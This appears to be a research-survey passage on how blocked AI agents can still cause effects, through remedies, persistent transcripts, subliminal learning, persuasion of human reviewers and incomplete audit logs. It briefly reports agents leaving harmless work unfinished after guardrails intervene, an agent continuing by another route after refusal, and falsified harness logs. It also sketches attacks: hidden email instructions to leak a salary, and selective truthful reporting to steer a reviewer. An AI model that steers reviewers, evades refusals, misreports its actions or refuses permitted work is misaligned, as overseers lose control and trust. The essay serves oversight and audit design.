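Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, work out which later steps can clear a refusal. Their system labels the agent's context with who may see the information in it and how far to trust it. As the agent reads more, the label can stay the same or become more restrictive, but never less. A refused call comes back with a list of possible remedies, which depend on the reason:

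| Reason for the refusal | What can clear it |
|---|---|
| The recipient may not see something the agent has read, or the information is not trusted enough | Approval for this exact call, or an approved tool that cleans the data or settles an unknown label |
| A required earlier action has not happened | Completing that action, or a waiver |
| An action that rules out this call has already happened | Only a waiver, because the record of completed actions never shrinks |
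| The call would bring in data that restricts later actions | Accepting the restriction, or making the call in a separate branch of the conversation |

Reading more data never clears a refusal of the first kind. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a search through the permitted steps finds a way to clear the refusal if one exists in their model, and otherwise stops with an empty result. An empty result rules out clearing the refusal only within the model, because somebody may later change an access list that the model leaves out.

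In a test of 20 simulated corporate tasks, each run 10 times, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 176 of the 200 runs (88%). With the remedies removed but the refusals kept, it completed only 35%. No attack succeeded in either version, so in this test the remedies made the agent far more useful without a measured loss of safety.

A log entry that reads "blocked" describes one call at one moment. If an agent asks to refund a customer, APPA may refuse because a manager has not approved the refund. Once the manager approves, the same refund can go ahead. The refusal was correct and the log is accurate, but the customer still receives the money. APPA can check that an action has not already happened, but this check covers only actions that the system has recorded as successful, so it does not show that the agent never tried.

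### What remains after the run

A refusal usually stays in the agent's context for the rest of the session, and an agent that saves notes may carry it into later sessions. APPA can limit this by having the agent work in a branch, which is a copy of the conversation. Abandoning the branch leaves the original transcript and label unchanged, but it does not undo actions that succeeded in the branch.

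Saved transcripts can also affect other agents. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes guardrails learned from records of coding agents behaving abnormally. The system adds 15 of these guardrails to a coding agent, so one agent's behaviour in an old session can restrict another agent in a new one. In 55 of 300 test runs, the agent left harmless work unfinished after a guardrail intervened.

A developer might also use transcripts to train a new model, and removing the objectionable passages first may not be enough. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a preference through data that has nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the experiment:

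1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls.
2. The teacher produces unrelated material, such as lists of numbers.
3. A filter removes anything that refers to the trait.
4. The researchers train a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on what is left.
5. They train a control student on similar material from a model without the trait, and ask both students neutral questions.

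The student often picks up the teacher's trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed this on open models and extended it to politicians. In one case, the model Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. But the effect varied widely, and another model, Ministral, showed almost none.

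The main limit is that teacher and student generally have to share a base model, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also states when summarising the original result. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. They counted a student as affected if it gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. In one family of small models, 97% of students with the same base model as their teacher were affected, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% were affected, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

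Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depended on the settings of LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and disappeared with full training. It also usually faded when the student's test instructions differed from its training instructions. Tang and colleagues later found transfer with full training, though in a much smaller model.

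None of these experiments used refused proposals, so they do not show that a blocked agent passes on its traits this way. But a developer who trains an agent's successor on its transcripts may well start from the same base model, and transfer is strongest when the two models share a base. Leaving the refused proposals out of the training data would prevent them from having this effect, but removing only the forbidden content might not.

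## What happens when a person reads the blocked proposal?

Most gates show refusals to people as well as to the agent. If an engineer reads a blocked request to restart a web service, agrees with it and restarts the service by hand, the agent has affected the service through her.

Operators try to reduce the capacity of a covert channel, such as a shared rate limit, as far as they can, but a review screen needs capacity to show people what the agent proposed. Like Lampson's bill, the screen is a legitimate channel that can carry more than its owner wants.

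The restart satisfies Haigh and Young's definition because the agent's influence passed through the gate. A restart that the engineer carried out because the agent had lied to her would satisfy it too. An operator who cares about the difference needs a policy for what the screen may show and some idea of how people respond to it.

### Display as a deliberate exception

Declassification is a deliberate, permitted exception to a rule against information flow. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give the example of a company that publishes the average salary from a secret database. A login page makes a smaller exception each time it rejects a password, because the user learns that the guess was wrong. Strict noninterference would forbid both, so the designer has to say which releases are acceptable. Sabelfeld and Sands sort such policies by four questions, which also apply to a blocked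 proposal:

- What may the screen show? It could be only the action and the name of the service, or the agent's whole explanation as well.
- Who controls the release? The agent might write the text itself, or the gate might compose it from the arguments of the call.
- Where may the release happen? The operator might allow it on the review screen but not in a log that other programs read.
- When may it happen? The gate might have to remove customer data first.

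A policy that addresses only one of these questions can fail on another. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a shop may reveal at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. The rule restricts what the shop releases but not who picks the digits, so an attacker can ask for different digits with each purchase and assemble the whole number. A gate that shows reviewers only the first 100 characters of each explanation has the same weakness if the agent can make unlimited proposals.

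The restart raises a question of integrity because untrusted text affects a trusted decision. The matching exception is endorsement, which means treating untrusted data as trusted, and Sabelfeld and Sands suggest that the same four questions apply to it. The engineer endorses a request when she acts on it, not when it is displayed, and she usually doesn't record which parts she believed.

### Who controls what the reviewer sees

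Zdancewic and Myers proposed a stricter standard in 2001, called robust declassification. As Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explain it, a system may release information, but an attacker must have no control over what it releases or whether it releases anything. Let view(s, a) be what an observer sees when the system starts in state s and the attacker does a. In simplified notation, a release is robust if, for all states s and s′ and all attacks a and a′,

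view(s, a) = view(s′, a) ⇒ view(s, a′) = view(s′, a′)

In other words, if the observer cannot tell two secrets apart under one attack, no other attack makes them distinguishable.

Suppose the observer is an outside contractor who reviews blocked requests, and the agent has read a file containing a manager's salary, which is either 40,000 or 50,000. An email in the agent's inbox may contain a hidden instruction to quote the salary. The contractor sees the same restart request for both salaries if the instruction is absent, but a different number for each salary if it is present, so the release is not robust. The example takes four runs, one for each combination of salary and email. Lecture notes from the University of Oregon also count four runs for robust declassification, compared with two for noninterference and one for ordinary correctness.

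An agent that writes free text controls both parts of the release, because it chooses whether to make a proposal and what to put in it. It may also influence when a person gets involved, since repeated blocks can send its next request to a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides on most commands, but the program goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

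Full robustness would be too strict for a review queue, because the agent could not even choose which service to ask about. Myers and colleagues therefore define qualified robustness, which allows untrusted code limited influence at marked points. Their definition treats an endorsed value as if it could have been anything. For a gate, this means the operator should be willing to let the reviewer see any request the agent can make. This is feasible if the agent picks from a short list, but very hard if it can write free text.

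Sabelfeld and Sands also suggest a notion of robust endorsement, where untrusted data should not influence the decision to trust it. An engineer who restarts the service because the agent's explanation sounds convincing does not meet this standard. She comes closer if she first checks the service's own memory graph.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) builds some of these ideas into software that runs agents. When an action needs approval, the system creates a request of a fixed type, with a preview in a standard form. It treats delivery to a person as an information flow and checks it against labels for secrecy and trust. More sensitive data may need a release that covers one exact message to one recipient, and the system uses up that release when it sends the message. A release does not make the data more trustworthy. Zhang does not claim that the system stops a trusted recipient from forwarding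 what they have read. The person who accepts an approval is part of the trusted computing base.

### Sixteen requests or 1,000 characters

An operator can limit the agent's control by replacing free text with a form. Suppose the agent may request one of four actions on one of four services. This gives 16 possible requests, so each carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, or about 4.1 if making no request counts as another outcome.

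Free text carries far more information than a form. Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), estimated how much by asking people to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the guesser got 89 right on the first try. A letter that a reader can predict carries little information, so the number of guesses needed gives upper and lower limits on the information per letter. Shannon concluded that ordinary literary English carries roughly one bit per letter. At that rate, an explanation of 1,000 characters carries about 1,000 bits, as much as 250 forms.

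The figure of 1,000 is approximate. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives Shannon's limits as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, or 600 to 1,300 bits for the whole explanation. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek repeated the guessing game with language models in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025). Their results fell within Shannon's limits when the models had seen about 100 characters, and the information per character kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters. Poems were less predictable than web pages, and an explanation full of file names and error codes may also be less predictable.

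These figures are averages for normal writing, but capacity is a maximum. If the agent could send any string of letters and spaces, the limit would be log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits per character, so 1,000 characters could carry about 4,750 bits. A human reviewer would notice a page of random letters, but a program reading the same queue might not flag it.

A form also prevents the agent from quoting a salary, pleading urgency or inventing a reason. The operator can decide in advance how an engineer should respond to each of the 16 requests, which nobody could do for every possible page of text.

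However, the engineer loses the agent's reason for the request. The form has no space for an error message the agent has found that explains the fault, and a problem that needs an action outside the form's sixteen will not appear on it. She also loses evidence about the agent. An explanation that repeats an attacker's instructions would alert her to an attack, while a bare request to restart the payments service looks the same whoever prompted it.

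Prompts with too little information have already contributed to accidents. Zhong and colleagues found that user review played a part in 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 31 of these, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. One example was `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

A better form would get its details from software that the operator trusts. The gate could add the service's memory use, the number of people connected and whether a restart would lose their work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, similarly recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, and suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. Such details help the engineer without giving the agent more room to write,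 but the agent may be able to alter the measurements. For example, an agent running a heavy analysis on the same machine could raise the memory figure shown next to its own request.

The form would not have prevented the restart in the example. "Restart the web service" is one of the 16 requests, and the engineer might have agreed with it based on those 4 bits alone. The form does limit everything else the agent could have told her.

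The program that displays a request can also act on its text. For example, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft patched in 2025, could let a crafted email expose internal data without the user clicking anything.

### Evidence that AI-written text changes people's minds

The largest experiments on this question concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

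Some participants only read a 200-word message, which is closer to reading a blocked proposal. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points for each model. Two hundred words of English is around 1,100 characters, roughly the amount of text in the comparison above.

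The most persuasive approach was to give people a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be persuasive. But the models told to use facts and evidence were often less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. An agent's explanation could affect an engineer similarly if it contains more technical claims than she has time to check.

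*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters (95% confidence interval 3.1–6.1).

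In one condition, a model wrote at human speed and length, averaging about 55 words per message instead of 294. This reduced its effect by 4.2 points, from roughly 14 to roughly 10, and the model did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The result suggests that a length limit would reduce an agent's influence but leave much of it. It only weakly supports any particular limit, because the model also wrote more slowly and participants still had a whole conversation with it.

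An experiment with 2,888 participants also measured what people do, rather than what they say they believe. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the model gave on average 14.7 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers, and 21.3 pence more than a control group.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an engineer may restart a service within minutes of reading the request, before any similar effect has had time to fade.

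### How far this applies to technical review

The models in these experiments had instructions to persuade, while most agents are trying to finish a task. The participants had little at stake and no easy way to test a claim about public policy. An engineer can open the service's logs, and she may have to explain the outage to her manager. These differences suggest she would be harder to persuade.

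Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Knowing more about an issue reduced the models' advantage over human persuaders only slightly, from 7.0 points among less knowledgeable participants to 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. Political knowledge is a poor proxy for engineering skill, but this result gives no reason to expect that expertise would remove the effect entirely.

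The experiments establish that a page of text from a model can change what people think, and the donations show that conversation can change what they do. Neither result measures how often a blocked request changes an engineer's decision, so 7 points of political agreement should not be converted into a 7% chance that an engineer restarts a service. Measuring that would require an experiment with engineers and real requests.

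### How carefully people read requests

People who approve agents' requests all day may stop reading the explanations, which then cannot persuade them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the program's permission prompts and suggests that manual review can become habitual. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

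A high approval rate alone is poor evidence that reviewers are careless. If 1% of commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99%, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. According to the website Hyrax, human testers in Anthropic's study caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

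Anthropic used these figures to justify a change to its own product, so an independent test would be valuable, but other research describes the same problem. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviews research and commercial products, warns that relying on user approval creates a high risk that people will tire of the prompts and grant too much permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, or a need to keep moving, more than growing trust.

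People seem to treat plans differently from individual prompts. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but a user can also reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem, so the rejection rates for plans and prompts do not measure the same kind of judgement.

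All of these figures concern requests that will run if the user agrees. After a block, the engineer has to carry out the action herself, and the refusal is a sign that something may be wrong with it. Both should make her less likely to follow the agent's suggestion. But if the review screen has an "approve anyway" button, she no longer has to do the extra work, and the approval figures become much more relevant.

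Fatigue also changes which part of a proposal has an effect. A reviewer who reads carefully filters the agent's actions, but its explanation can influence her. If she becomes so tired that she approves everything, the explanation no longer influences her, but whatever action the agent chose goes ahead. Shortening the text does little to help her then, because she needs fewer requests.

A reviewer who refuses a request may also not know what she has prevented. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another approach. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent was still within the intended boundary.

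### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke addressed the agent's incentives in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. If its developers reward it for accurate predictions, it may do best by choosing a prediction that comes true because people read it. For example, its prediction of a bank run could lead people to withdraw their money and so cause the run.

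Their counterfactual oracle removes this incentive as follows:

1. The oracle writes its answer.
2. A random event, which the oracle cannot affect, decides whether to hide the answer from everyone.
3. If the answer stays hidden, an automatic system later compares it with what happened and gives it a score.
4. If people read the answer, the oracle gets the same fixed score whatever it wrote.

Let H equal 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, and let the fixed score be 0. The reward is then

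reward = H × accuracy(answer, outcome)

The oracle can earn a reward only for an answer that nobody reads, so it gains nothing from influencing readers. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody sees the prediction.

The operator could ask whether the web service will crash in the next hour. Suppose the system hides 5% of the answers. To collect 1,000 scored answers, it has to ask 20,000 questions, and the engineers never see those 1,000 answers, including some correct warnings of a crash. Hiding fewer answers would mean fewer missed warnings but slower training.

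The method also needs an outcome that software can score without anybody acting on the answer. Software can score "Will the service crash?" this way, but not "What is the best way to redesign the service?", because nobody can judge the design until someone has built it. The prediction also describes what would happen if nobody read it. "The service will crash at three o'clock" could be correct in that case but turn out false because an engineer reads it and restarts the service at two.

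A counterfactual oracle still influences its readers. The design only removes the reward for choosing an answer because of that influence, and only if training on the score has produced a system that pursues the score. Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the influence directly by making the system choose from a short list of answers, much as the form with 16 requests does.

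Hiding some proposals at random would also let an operator with no interest in oracles measure how much the agent influences its reviewers. Suppose engineers restart the service by hand within an hour of 30% of the blocked requests they see and 4% of those the system hides. The 26-percentage-point difference estimates the effect of showing the request.

### Wanted and unwanted influence

An operator could reasonably reply that the restart was oversight working as it should, and that calling it a failure would mean calling every useful alarm a failure. The agent noticed a problem and lacked permission to fix it, so an engineer who had permission looked at the evidence and decided what to do.

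The benefit of having a person review a blocked proposal is itself an effect, so an operator should not try to eliminate the proposal's effect on the reviewer, and can no longer claim that a blocked agent has no effects. The operator still has to separate the influence they want from the other influence that comes through the same screen.

One test is whether the engineer would have made the same decision if trusted monitoring software had given her an accurate account of the same facts. If the service was leaking memory and she would have restarted it after reading that account, the agent influenced her by telling her something she needed to know. If she restarted it because the agent invented a deadline, or left out that 300 customers were in the middle of a purchase, the accurate account would have led her to a different decision. This test resembles Dongol's comparison between an agent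 under attack and a well-behaved reference.

The test can miss an agent that causes an effect by choosing which true facts to report. Suppose two services are leaking memory and an attacker wants one of them to go down during a sale. The agent reports only that one, and everything it writes is true. The engineer checks the memory graph, finds the leak and restarts the service, as she would have done after an accurate report from any other source. Restarting that service was a sound decision, but the attacker chose which service she restarted and when. She could guard against this by checking every service before acting on a request about one, but that would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save her.

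## What do signed records of refusals prove?

An engineer can check a blocked request against the running service, but an auditor three months later usually has only the records the operator kept. Several groups have designed signed records of refusals for such audits, and some call the result a proof. A signed record can show that a system logged a refusal and that nobody has changed the entry since. Showing that nothing else happened is much harder, because the evidence for that is a lack of records showing otherwise.

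### Hash chains and signatures

A hash chain links the entries of a log so that nobody can change one without disturbing the rest. With each entry eᵢ, the log stores a hash computed from that entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Suppose a gate logs three refusals and somebody later edits the second. The edited entry no longer matches its stored hash, so anyone who recomputes the hash chain will find the edit. But *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for audit trails, acknowledges that an intruder who controls the storage could recompute the whole chain after the change. The operator can guard against this by giving the latest hash to an outside party, a practice called anchoring.

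A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote an entry. The gate signs the entry with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks logs from level 0 (no protection), through append-only and hash-chained logs, to level 3 (signatures that a third party can verify).

Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, sets out what each mechanism can and cannot support:

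| Mechanism | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The entry matches the version the operator committed to | Whether the entry is true and whether others are missing |
| External anchor | The hash existed by a certain time | Exactly when the event happened |
| Signature | A particular key signed the entry | Whether the signer was honest |
| Sequence numbers | The order that the writer declared | Whether other events happened in parallel |

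### Altered entries and missing entries

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if nothing is missing from it. Hash chains and signatures protect integrity. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system that combines several of these mechanisms, lists completeness as a non-goal because it cannot guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding tool, and then made aider write false entries while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the log after aider wrote it. They also kept a second log outside aider, and comparing the two exposed all 28 falsehoods. They examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an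 outsider could check without trusting the framework.

Refusals can be missing from a log even if nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, another coding tool, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent refuses the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of 28 runs, Dai and colleagues found replies missing from 19 logs, either for this reason or because a call had an invalid argument. Each log looked orderly, and the researchers discovered the gaps only because they had the second log.

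Sequence numbers reveal some missing entries. If a recorder numbers its entries and the auditor receives 1, 2 and 4, entry 3 is missing. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in systems of several agents, uses this method but limits its guarantee to channels that have a recorder. An action that bypasses the gate and its recorder never gets a number.

Brömme suggests measuring coverage against a list of events that should have happened:

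C = M / N

C is M/N, where N is the number of expected events and M is the number of those events that have a valid record. If a gate should have logged 200 decisions and the log has valid records for 198 of them, C is 0.99. The auditor must get N from a source other than the log, because otherwise missing entries are left out of both N and M, and C is always 1. Even when N comes from another source, a C of 1 does not rule out events that nobody expected.

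Nobody can list an agent's proposals in advance, but the model provider may have its own copy of them. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from one set of runs, and every copy matched their outside log exactly. An auditor could use such copies to count the proposals that a gate should have logged.

### The Refusal Digest

*Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) proposes a signed document called a Refusal Digest. Sabey, of Continuity Laboratories, submitted the paper in July 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The draft is not a standard and expires in January 2027.

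A digest reports one run of a published set of tests, called probes. Each probe tries to make the system do something that it should refuse:

1. The operator sets up a new, isolated copy of the system for the probe.
2. The probe attempts a forbidden change, such as ratifying an illegal amendment to the system's rules.
3. The digest records whether the system refused, the exact error message it returned, and the complete log of the attempt.
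4. The digest also lists the forbidden event types, which are the entries that the log would contain if the attempt had succeeded. For the amendment, one of these is `AmendmentRatified`.
5. After the last probe, the operator signs the whole document.

A dishonest operator might run the tests once and publish the same logs every month. To make this harder, each digest contains a run seed, a 32-byte number that determines the test identifiers and the order of independent steps. A log made with one seed does not match a digest with a different seed. The probes and forbidden event types stay the same in every run, so readers know what the operator tested.

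Anyone who has the operator's public key can then make six checks without contacting the operator:

1. **Structure.** The document has the right format, and every probe has an outcome and a list of forbidden event types. Every refusal includes an error message.
2. **Proof.** The document's hash matches the recorded one, and the operator's signature is valid.
3. **Probe evidence.** The hash of every log entry is correct, and so is any signature on it.
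4. **Absence.** The log of a refused probe contains none of the forbidden event types.
5. **Summary.** The stated numbers of attempts and refusals match the probes in the document.
6. **Seed.** The identifiers and the order of steps in the log match those computed from the seed, for every probe whose rules the verifier knows.

A digest can pass all six checks even though the system failed a probe, because it may accurately record an unexpected pass. To find out whether the system refused every attempt, a reader must also check that the number of refusals equals the number of attempts.

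Sabey states the main limits. The operator tests its own system and vouches for the result, so the digest does not show that an independent party ran the probes. The digest does not cover attacks outside the test set or the time between runs. It also does not identify which build the operator tested, so a relying party has to take the operator's word that the same build is in use.

The fourth check tests only whether the log contains the forbidden entry, so it would pass if a faulty system ratified the amendment without logging it. The third check can pass with unsigned entries, although a verifier must report them. The operator may choose the seed, so the seed does not establish the date of the run. Sabey recommends registering each digest with an outside timestamping service, so that an operator cannot backdate a clean digest after an incident.

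A digest is more like a test certificate than a log. It may be good evidence that the gate refuses certain requests, but someone investigating a particular blocked agent can't use it to learn what the agent proposed or what happened on the real server.

### Matching every attempt with an outcome

Another Internet-Draft, *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), covers refusals in ordinary use. It defines records for requests that an AI system declines, such as a request for a harmful image. Kamimura is at the VeritasChain Standards Organization, and the October 2026 version is also a work in progress. SCITT is an IETF design in which a transparency service keeps an append-only log of signed statements and gives a receipt for each one.

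The AI system must record an attempt before it starts any safety check. It later records exactly one outcome for that attempt, so the totals must satisfy

attempts = denials + generations + errors

If a service registers 1,000 attempts, 40 denials, 949 generations and 10 errors, one attempt has no outcome and an auditor can ask why. But if somebody removes a denied attempt and its denial from a complete set, the totals still balance. To detect the removal, the auditor needs the transparency service's own log or another commitment to the full set. Neither would show a request that the system never registered.

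The draft covers generated content, not agents' actions, though an action gate could log proposed actions in the same way. Kamimura reports no known outside implementations.

The wording became more cautious as the work developed. According to the source file of an early version, *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs*, "Verifiable Refusal Record" replaced the term "Negative Proof". The new term means evidence that the system logged a refusal, and its definition includes the caveat that this does not rule out unlogged generation. The October version also drops the claim that early registration "prevents" selective logging and describes only what registration makes detectable.

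### Proofs that an action did not run

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) uses the stronger word "proof". Wang's system gives each action a certificate that different kinds of agent software can share, and one possible result is a `non_execution_proof`. This is meant to ensure that a blocked action leaves evidence someone can inspect later, rather than just a missing execution log.

How much a non-execution proof shows depends on when the system observed the action. Wang therefore labels each approval by how enforceable it was. With a `pre_execution_gate`, the system can stop the action before it has side effects. With `observe_only`, the system receives evidence afterwards, so nobody can claim that it stopped anything. A non-execution proof labelled `observe_only` mostly repeats what other software reported.

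Wang tested the system on 96 recorded cases across four types of agent software. Every case had a stable record that the system could replay, but the average completeness of the receipts was only 0.516, meaning the records contained about half of the expected reports from stages such as the check before a tool call. A stable record can therefore still have large gaps. Wang attributes the low figure to deliberately including software that gives only weak or late evidence.

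Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, define the gap more precisely. In their example, an agent looks up a share price and then tries to place an order with a broker. The gate denies the order and a separate recorder seals the decision. A validator later checks that every event e descending from the denial satisfies

effect(e) = none

The validator rejects a record that contains a trade after the denial. If somebody made the trade without recording it, the validator finds no violation, because its rule applies only to recorded events. Rhodes and Kang count this as a failure of trace completeness, which requires the record to contain every lasting change within the system's declared boundary.

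They prove that the record will be complete in this sense under three conditions:

- Only one component, the effector, has credentials that can make lasting changes within the boundary.
- The effector must receive a sealed acknowledgement from the recorder before it makes each change.
- The recorder's signing key remains secure.

A forgotten administrator password would violate the first condition. Their main theorem includes such failures in its limit on the probability that an attacker with realistic computing power gets the validator to accept a record that breaks one of the system's guarantees:

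P ≤ negligible + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

Strong cryptography makes the first term negligible. The other terms are the chances that a change escapes the record, that the system uses an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock goes backwards. If ε_tc is 1%, better signatures cannot bring the limit below 1%. In tests, the validator rejected every altered trace over 10,000 trials of each type, but Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that this follows from the design. The tests did not measure how often a real change would escape the record.

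*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) uses separate records for the decision, the instruction, the execution and the observed effect, rather than a single "proof". A signed decision to block an action does not show that the instruction reached the software that would have run the action. An execution record marked "suppressed" is better evidence, but it is still a report by that software and could be false. If a record is missing, AIREP marks the check as missing, never as passed.

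### When a claim is auditable

These designs describe what to record, but an auditor usually starts from a sentence that somebody wants to verify. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts a method from professional auditing to such sentences. A claim is auditable when four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period that the claim covers
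- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule

"Our agent is safe" fails this test before the auditor opens a single log. For claims that every action in scope meets a policy, Zhao's rule gives three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that an authentic action within the scope violated the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
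- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action within the scope, and every action complied.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds, and the auditor names the missing record.

In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditable version of this claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant, a permission naming the recipient and the exact attachment, before the agent sends each email. The agent, the authorization server that issues grants, and the mail gateway each write a separate log.

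| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Undecidable, because a configuration does not record any emails |
| B | All three logs agree about one email, and the grant came before it | This email complies, but the claim needs the same for every other one |
| C | The agent's chat window logged a confirmation and the gateway delivered the email, but the complete grant log has no grant for it | The March claim is contradicted |
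| D | An email has no grant reference, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state C, the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, which does not count as a grant under the policy. The verdict does not show what the user understood or intended. In state D, it would be a mistake to call the email a violation, because a grant may have existed and been lost with the server's log.

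The fourth email in state E is the clearest case of a valid signed log that may be incomplete. The agent may have sent the email by a path it does not log, or its log may have dropped the entry. A person may also have used the agent's account, in which case the claim does not cover the email. We cannot tell from the valid signature which of these happened. Zhao suggests having the gateway record which program sent each email.

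### Why a valid log may not be enough

Zhao proves that three conditions are necessary under a simple model. In this model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records and may leave actions out but never invents them. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them. A "world" is one possible history together with its records. A decision rule is sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one.

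The proofs rely on a short lemma. Suppose two worlds have identical records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. A sound rule must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

Suppose an agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing the independent records, and the audited party could leave that action out of its own log. Then for any world where the claim is true, there is another with the same records where it is false. By the lemma, no sound rule can support the claim. Supporting it therefore requires coverage, meaning evidence that would reveal the extra action.

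**Authorization.** Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each action and its exact details, but the independent records do not show this approval for one action. The records could then be the same even if nobody had approved it, so again, no sound rule can support the claim of authorization.

Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the audited party's log entries do not show that the log is complete. If an action was never logged, they all still verify, because the omission does not alter any of them.

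Contradicting a claim of no effects takes much less evidence than proving it. One email and a complete grant log with no matching grant are enough, because the records show that the email was sent, and a complete log would include any grant for it.

These results follow quickly from the assumptions, but they identify what an operator has to provide. The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is generous, since Dai and colleagues' altered harness did invent entries. Without that assumption, supporting a claim would be no easier, but an auditor would need an independent record of an action before using that action to contradict a claim. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Zhao has not tested the method on real audits.

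### A worksheet for "the blocked agent caused no effects"

Zhao's worksheet can be applied to the claim that people make about action gates. Suppose a company runs an agent on one of its servers for a day, refuses every proposal, and then says that the blocked agent caused no effects. The company could fill in the worksheet like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "The blocked agent caused no effects." |
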